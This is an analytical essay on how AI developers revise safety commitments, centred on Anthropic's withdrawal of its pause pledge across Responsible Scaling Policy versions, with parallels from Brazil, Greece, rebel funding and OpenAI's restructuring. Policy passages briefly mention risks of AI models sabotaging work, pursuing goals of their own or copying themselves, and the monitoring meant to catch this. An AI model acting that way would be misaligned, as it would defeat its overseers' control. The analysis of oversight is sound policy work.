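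The exact rates deserve some caution. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis being tested, made the final decisions. The checks also used language models, and no other person coded the changes independently. All the models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. When two of them recoded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent.

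The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If one silent change in the 20-change example were split into three, the strict rate would rise from 60 to 64 per cent, even though the company had done nothing different. Zhu gets a strict rate of 49 per cent when counting by section of the document. Nobody has made the same count for other industries, so it is hard to say whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions. It seems safest to conclude that a reader who trusts the company's summary will miss a large share of the changes.

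### Grading the companies

Few people will compare two versions of a policy themselves, so audience costs depend on someone doing it for them. The Midas Project, a non-profit, logs edits to AI companies' policies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most prominent attempt to turn such findings into public pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes it twice a year with the stated aim of creating "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

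Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all moved the goalposts by weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if their models came close to specified dangers, in some cases making the promise depend on what competitors did.

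The three assessments of frameworks and companies measure different things, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Material changes silent, strict measure (Zhu) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 62%, leaving out redlined revisions | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 57% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
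| Google DeepMind | 20% | 63% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 86% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | No account published | F |

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework as it stood in May 2025, before the company withdrew its pause pledge.

Mistral objected to its grade in a statement reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can then add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. The first objection has some force, since a company that gives its weights away can't control how they are used and will do badly on any measure of control. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral also didn't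 answer the survey, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that the institute had approached the company "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Other companies had replied to the previous edition, in December 2025. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it invested heavily in safety research, tested its models rigorously with independent experts, and shared its frameworks and results. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message. None of these replies addressed a specific finding.

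There are reasons to discount the grades. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. The individual grades are confidential. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures, so a firm can score better by publishing more, without behaving better. Still, companies appear to care about the result. Five of the nine completed the latest survey. Tegmark said that hardly any had wanted to take part at first and that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

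The scores give a rough idea of how much a company is penalized for breaking a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published before Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, gave the company 2.67 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4. In July 2026, after the withdrawal, Anthropic scored 2.66. OpenAI's score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28 in the same period, just enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C. Improvements elsewhere may have hidden a larger penalty for Anthropic, and the institute did urge the company to restore the pledge, but someone who looked only at the overall grade would not have known that Anthropic had dropped it.

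## How Anthropic made and withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. When the company made it, language models were, as Anthropic (2026) later put it, essentially chat interfaces. By the time it withdrew the promise, its own models were among the most capable in the world. A pause could then have meant giving up a leading position, so the pledge had become much harder to keep.

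### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve over time. It covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what those models would be like.

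Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. For example, if a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to wait until the required ASL-3 protections were ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

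Anthropic kept the power to amend its policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board but cannot veto an amendment. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Anthropic describes these governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy.

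Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the first version had only a narrow exception for rivals. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Ordinary competition from another company would hardly have met that description.

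### Three revisions that kept the pledge

In October 2024 Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it widened the exception that depended on rivals' actions. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

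Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but doesn't mention the wider exception. That change revised the clause that mattered most to the pledge, turning an exception for emergencies into one for competition.

The same revision made the thresholds more flexible. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but now treated it as a checkpoint that would lead to more testing. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and stopped specifying the tests in advance. These changes were partly a response to its first year's experience. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it did not strictly follow version 1.0, including one round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic methods for drawing out a model's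 abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. The commitment was meant to ensure that the next stopping point was defined before anyone reached it. The company argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

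In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft by an employee. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time that month. A lower standard is easier to meet in time, so the change made a pause less likely even though the pledge stayed the same. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which contained this change, still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

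By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, the point at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confirming this was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

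### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the general commitment to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. It split the remaining measures into those it would take regardless of what its rivals did and those it thought every leading developer should take. It said it could not commit to the second group unilaterally.

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
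|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than past ones | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
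| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they won't do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument covering powerful states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

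Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest in the last row, where the recommended security would have to resist attackers backed by the most capable governments. Anthropic promises research towards that level of security but does not promise to reach it before building the model.

Two new kinds of document now serve some of the old pledge's purposes. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", but says it will openly grade its progress and try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. By April it had reported meeting two of the goals, by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

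The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some that only its employees use. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. But if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust can therefore veto such a report, though it can't veto changes to the policy.

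Anthropic must also get an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outsider couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish their criticisms. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required a review, but it said it was already running trials.

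### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

The first is a clear lead, meaning that Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay as long as it needs to, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

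The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. If a single competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

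Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models. If all three rivals can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match them or wait. If even one cannot, neither condition holds, and Anthropic has no duty to delay, however weak its own argument is. It also has no duty to delay if it lacks good evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safety work, because both conditions require that evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

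Anthropic has revised the text four times since. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic may also pause in other situations, and the company called this a clarification of what was already true. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The latest version found is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

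Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps both conditions for delay, and Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the conditions don't cover. This version also defines a highly capable model more precisely, using two tests, either of which is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the second test with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

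The second test isn't met if automated research only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady. Anthropic says it wants to catch the moment when AI starts improving itself dramatically, and that this moment has been hard to define. Under this test, AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research before either duty to delay applied.

### The case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that a lone pause may not reduce the risk, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one stops while others continue, it says, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

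Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic. He thought that a company that paused alone in the political climate of 2026 would look alarmist, and that rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity. He accepted that a unilateral pause might sometimes be right, but had little confidence that anyone could specify the circumstances in advance.

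The second argument is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also released before such trials finish. If Anthropic paused over evidence like this, it might not convince anyone else to follow.

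Karnofsky also argued that rigid rules were distorting the company's safety work. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long and expensive pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, however. The requirements were also so far out of reach that they gave staff little practical guidance. For example, the security standard against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research institute RAND that Anthropic quotes. Karnofsky thought the ASL-3 rules against jailbreaks had worked much better because they were difficult but achievable, and that they had made many teams cooperate on a problem they might otherwise have neglected.

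Finally, defenders say the policy was always open to revision. Karnofsky had expected it to change a great deal, as most first attempts do, and wanted people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening a rule is wrong. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and said Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

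### The case against it

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critics' most detailed case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that also collects reactions from others. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change early, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and has to accept the consequences, even if breaking them was right.

Much of his evidence is what employees said. When someone complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He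 says Karnofsky was an exception, and had described the commitment to him as weaker.

Hubinger answered that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic couldn't move them. Habryka responded that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He also thinks Anthropic gained from the stronger impression, because it made working there more acceptable to people who worried about AI.

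Mowshowitz sees the withdrawal as part of a pattern. Before the policy existed, many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and people who objected were told that it had never promised not to. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, says that employees gave him first this assurance and then the scaling policy as reasons to worry less. Someone who relied on both would naturally find a third set of commitments hard to believe.

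The broader objection is that a promise was never a constraint if its maker drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to point to less careful rivals whenever delay would be expensive. He notes that the 2024 exception applied when a rival had reached a dangerous threshold first and Anthropic would add little to the risk, but Anthropic is now willing to reach such thresholds first. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause.

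Very few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, even though he wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. He complains that Anthropic should never have published a promise it couldn't keep.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception for rivals, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred dropping the pledge, because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not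 lowered any protection already in place, and that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

They still had several worries. Under the pause pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have embarrassed Anthropic, whereas a Risk Report admitting high risk probably won't cause the same alarm. Other developers had copied Anthropic's framework and might now copy the withdrawal but not the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggested modest promises it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

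They think the loss was limited partly because they believe Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway. If so, the old pledge was already weak. That supports both Anthropic's decision to be honest about it and the critics' complaint about how the company had presented it.

### Text, impressions and foresight

Anthropic could always amend the policy, as its defenders say, and after October 2024 the pledge did depend on rivals to some extent. But the original wording was far closer to an unconditional promise, and Anthropic itself had called it unilateral. In February 2026 the company changed the policy before the situation described in its exception had arisen, so it can't claim that it was simply following the terms. Karnofsky replies that a change at the last possible moment could have signaled a race to the bottom much more strongly than a principled revision, and that having two incompatible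 safety plans in the meantime would have confused staff. That is a reasonable argument for amending a promise early, but it doesn't show that Anthropic followed the promise's terms.

Version 3.0 was mostly an announced amendment, because Anthropic openly explained the main change, but Zhu counted many smaller changes that it didn't mention. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't follow, while it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

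The critics have the better case about what people were led to believe. Anthropic promoted the pause as the policy's most notable feature, at least one senior employee rebuked someone who doubted it, and Karnofsky concedes that the company gave the impression of a firmer commitment. How much people relied on the pledge is less clear. Habryka's account of private conversations is specific but comes from one person, and Karnofsky said he had seen few details of who had made important decisions because of the pledge. People rarely record this kind of reliance, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

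Some of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the pledge were harder to foresee in 2023 than others. The ambiguity of the thresholds looks like a real discovery, because the company found it by testing models that didn't exist when it made the pledge. Outsiders can check at least some of the evidence. The slow pace of regulation was also partly a surprise. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like. The sceptics had not misjudged it, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never trusted the policy, asked people to remember that he had been right.

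But Anthropic foresaw competition, and the first version already contained an exception for a reckless rival. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve, and had hoped governments would help by then. Karnofsky says he never thought companies should slow down alone if others wouldn't.

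This weakens the defence, because the newest reason isn't the strongest one for dropping the pledge. Ambiguous tests are a reason to design better ones, or to act cautiously when the results are unclear. Anthropic acted cautiously in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections without being sure it needed them, and it says the cost was reasonable. Ambiguity supports giving up the pause only in combination with competition, because rivals and governments are less likely to respond to a pause based on unclear results. Anthropic could have included a broad condition about rivals in the 2023 pledge, though the pledge would then probably have reassured people less.

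## Dependence on outside money

People who had relied on Anthropic's pause pledge could complain when the company withdrew it, but few of them controlled anything it needed. Lenders and investors usually have more leverage, because a government or company often needs more money after gaining power than before, and they can withhold it or charge more for it if a promise is broken. They have good reason to do this when the promise was made to them, but little reason when it was made to voters or the public. Sometimes they lend on terms that prevent the borrower from keeping those other promises.

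### Two governments and their creditors

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former union leader, had lost three presidential elections in Brazil before he ran again in 2002. His Workers' Party had often attacked the country's creditors, and while he led the polls, investors sold Brazilian bonds and the currency fell. On 22 June he published a "Letter to the Brazilian People". He still promised a new economic model with more growth and jobs, but he also promised to respect Brazil's contracts and obligations, and to keep the primary surplus as large as necessary to stop the domestic debt from growing and destroying confidence that the government would pay. A primary surplus is what remains of government revenue after all spending except interest, so it is roughly the money available for creditors.

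Lula's letter alone did not reassure investors. By late September 2002 they wanted over 20 percentage points more interest on Brazil's dollar bonds than on US government bonds. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had agreed in August to lend $30 billion, but it held back $24 billion until 2003, when the election's winner would be in office. It also required a primary surplus of at least 3.75 per cent of GDP. Lula accepted the agreement and won in October with 61 per cent of the vote.

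His finance minister, Antonio Palocci, then raised the target to 4.25 per cent. According to accounts from the time, the government met or beat its targets in each of the next three years. By the end of 2003, the extra interest on the dollar bonds had fallen below five percentage points.

Creditors could punish a breach quickly because much of Brazil's debt fell due soon, and the interest on most of the rest followed the dollar or the central bank's overnight rate. If investors lost confidence, the government's interest bill would rise within weeks. They could check the surplus every month, and each could sell without organising a protest or waiting for an election.

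This hurt some of Lula's longtime supporters. His government cut civil servants' pensions, and the party expelled four members of Congress who had opposed the cuts. He had promised to double the purchasing power of the minimum wage in four years, but it rose by far less. He did expand cash payments to poor families, and he had told voters about the surpluses four months before the election. The letter was therefore an announced change to his platform, unlike Fujimori's reversal in Peru. Lula might also have governed cautiously anyway, since he had already been moving towards the centre and had chosen a textile magnate as his running mate.

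Syriza, a party of the Greek radical left, did not adjust its platform in advance. In September 2014 it promised to have most of Greece's public debt written off, end the spending cuts and restore the minimum wage to €751 a month, while keeping the euro. It won the January 2015 election. By then other eurozone governments, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF held most of the debt. They withheld the last €7.2 billion of an existing loan programme until the new government accepted their conditions. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as ordinary collateral, which left Greek banks dependent on emergency credit that the ECB could limit.

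At the end of June the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the lenders' terms. The ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency credit, so the government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted terms that were at least as strict, in return for up to €86 billion in new loans.

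Syriza's defenders say the lenders left an elected government no choice about its central promises, and that even the IMF thought Greece could not repay its debts. The lenders reasonably answered that they had made promises to their own taxpayers, and that a Greek election could not free those taxpayers from the cost. Syriza had also promised both to end austerity and to keep the euro, which it could do only if the lenders gave way. When it had to choose, it kept the euro. Voters seem to have accepted this. They re-elected Tsipras in September, and the members of parliament who had left Syriza in protest won no seats.

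### Paying in stages

Greece's lenders had already handed over most of their money, which usually leaves a lender weaker. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to open a copper mine has to offer low taxes, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine and built a railway, it can't take them away, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain. It is a form of time inconsistency, and the company is in the same position as the inventor whose patent the state would now like to cancel.

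A funder can keep some leverage by holding back money or something else the recipient still needs. Suppose a funder plans to provide 100, and the recipient could gain 30 by breaking its promise. If the funder pays everything at the start, the recipient has no further money to lose and can break its promise at once. If the funder pays four instalments of 25, the recipient would forfeit 75 by breaking its promise after the first instalment and 50 after the second. After the third, only 25 remains, which is less than 30, so the recipient does better by breaking its promise. A last instalment of 40 would give it a reason to keep the promise until the final payment, but it would have no more money to lose after that.

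Staged payment therefore works best when there is always another payment to come. Brazil had to keep borrowing to replace its old debts, and Greek banks needed credit almost daily, so their creditors kept their leverage. Vernon's pattern also seems to fit mines and oil wells better than factories. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers in industries with fast-changing technology kept their bargaining power because host countries still wanted their newer technology.

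A funder who controls the next instalment can also use it to demand things the recipient never promised. The original supporters have nothing left to withhold, so they are in a weak position to object.

### Rebels and the civilians around them

If funders' leverage protects funders, it matters a lot who they are. Civil wars allow a comparison, because some rebels live off the local population while others get money from diamonds, drugs or a foreign sponsor.

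In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued that a movement's early finances determine what sort of people join it. A leader with money can attract recruits who want immediate pay. A leader without money can offer only promises about the future, and the people who accept are mostly committed to the cause or trust the leader through shared ties. A movement without money also needs food, shelter and information from villagers, so it has a reason to bargain with them and to discipline fighters who rob them.

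Weinstein interviewed former fighters and civilians in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army in Uganda began its war in 1981 with 27 guns and no rich backer, and it used violence fairly selectively. Renamo in Mozambique, which Rhodesia and then South Africa supported, looted and killed far more indiscriminately. In Peru he contrasted the main Shining Path organisation with its branch in the Upper Huallaga valley, which lived off the coca trade and behaved worse. The Peruvian comparison is the least convincing because the main organisation also massacred villagers, including 69 people at Lucanamarca in 1983, so a shortage of money doesn't guarantee restraint.

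Foreign sponsors, unlike diamonds, can object to how rebels treat civilians. Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood (2014) compared rebel groups' funding with records of deliberate killings of civilians. Foreign support generally went with more abuse, as Weinstein would expect. But groups with democratic sponsors, or sponsors from countries with strong human rights lobbies, abused civilians less than groups with other backers. Groups with several sponsors abused civilians more, apparently because no single sponsor could threaten to cut off their money. This suggests that a funder will sometimes enforce a promise made to third parties if its own public cares about those people and it supplies enough of the money that losing it would hurt the group. The evidence is correlational, though, and democracies may simply choose better-behaved rebels to support.

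In *The Wartime Origins of Democratization* (2016), Reyko Huang found that countries were more likely to move towards democracy after wars in which the rebels had relied heavily on civilians. Rebels who need ordinary people's help have to organise and politicise them, and those people then expect a share in power. In Nepal, for example, Maoist rebels depended on villagers during the war of 1996 to 2006, and in 2008 the country elected an assembly to write a new constitution.

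Museveni's record in Uganda is a reason not to expect too much from this. His movement had relied on civilians as heavily as almost any, and democracy was the first item in its ten-point programme. After taking power in 1986 he promised an interim government of four years, then extended it. He restricted party competition until 2005, the year parliament removed presidential term limits, and he was still president forty years after his victory. He had needed villagers to hide and feed his fighters, but he no longer needed them for that once he had an army and a treasury. Foreign donors later supplied a large part of his government's budget, and they generally cared more about economic reform than about party competition. His government kept its promises on economic reform much better than those on elections.

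### Pledges that investors dislike

Elected governments in rich countries face milder pressure, but they also tend to keep fewer pledges when they are more exposed to the world economy. Schneider and Thomson tested this in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, using the 12-country pledge data and an index of exposure that combines actual flows of trade and investment with the rules governing them. In countries and periods with exposure well below average (one standard deviation), a governing party had a 68 per cent chance of at least partly keeping a pledge, compared with 48 per cent when exposure was well above average. These estimates account for differences such as coalition government and economic growth.

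Schneider and Thomson suggest three possible causes for the 20-point gap: governments face unexpected changes in the world economy, treaties forbid some of what they promised, and companies and investors lobby or threaten to leave. Greater cross-border flows and stricter rules were each associated with fewer kept pledges, which fits the last two explanations. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence for the first, but they suspect their measure of uncertainty was too crude.

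Schneider and Thomson found that exposure to the world economy reduced the chance that a party kept a promise to expand programmes or raise taxes, but made no clear difference to promises to cut taxes or programmes, which investors usually like. The reduction was smaller for right-wing parties and disappeared for the most right-wing ones, such as the British Conservatives in the 1980s. These results suggest that open economies mainly hurt the promises investors dislike. Few of these governments depended on a particular lender as Greece did, but they did have to worry about where companies would invest next.

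Parties in more exposed countries don't seem to promise less to compensate. They made about as many pledges as parties elsewhere, and slightly more of their pledges were expensive. One example in the study is David Cameron's promise before the 2010 British election to reduce net migration below 100,000 a year. People who helped write it told the researchers that the party's leaders sincerely thought they could keep it.

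### OpenAI's investors set a deadline

AI developers depend on outside money more than most political parties or companies, because training a leading model requires huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and said it would be free from the need to generate financial returns. In 2019 it created a company that could accept investment but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

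In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The investors would pay $10 billion first, then up to $30 billion more by the end of the year. But if OpenAI had not restructured its business by 31 December, SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the restructuring did not happen within two years.

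OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no limit on returns, the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. SoftBank had paid in stages, much as Vernon's argument would recommend, and it got what it asked for. OpenAI had also planned to offer investors an end to the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with two state attorneys general.

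OpenAI's defenders can say that the profit cap was a way to raise money for the mission, and that by 2025 it had made it hard to raise enough. The non-profit's stake was worth around $130 billion on paper, far more than most charities will ever have. Critics reply that a profit cap matters only if a company becomes extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI removed the cap when that had started to look likely, and half of a $40 billion investment depended on removing it or finding another structure the investors would accept.

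### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times what it was in the same period of 2025. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. With that much cash, it doesn't look dependent on anyone.

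Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that the total is up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* puts it at more than that, with some agreements lasting until 2045. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists the largest cloud commitments by supplier, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of two of those commitments.

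| Supplier | Amount | Period, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chips) | $161 billion | Five years |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | $114.5 billion | |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | |
| AMD (chips) | More than $20 billion | |

The payments to SpaceXAI alone will come to about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once it delivers all the capacity. The yearly figure is more than Anthropic's entire revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. The company concludes in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Its revenue was still growing, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites an analyst's estimate that it had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end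 of October.

The totals may overstate what Anthropic would have to pay if it slowed down. According to *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm inter.capital, an earlier version of the SpaceX agreement let either side leave with 90 days' notice. But much of the rest is payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. The same page describes an investment by Amazon of $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones. If those milestones concern sales or use of computing power, as seems likely, Anthropic could lose the later payments if it paused for a long time.

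Anthropic warned investors that it has aims besides profit. It is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains this, gives the purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and refers buyers to risks arising from the company's governance. Shareholders may therefore earn less than they would from a company that pursued only profit, and they would find it hard to claim they weren't warned.

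Two critics read the filing in opposite ways. The Los Angeles Times columnist points out that the company guarantees neither its purpose nor its profits: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which the company says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. If he is right, investors have bought shares on the understanding that Anthropic will pursue what its safety promises are supposed to restrain. The warning about its purpose allows the company to slow down but does not require it to.

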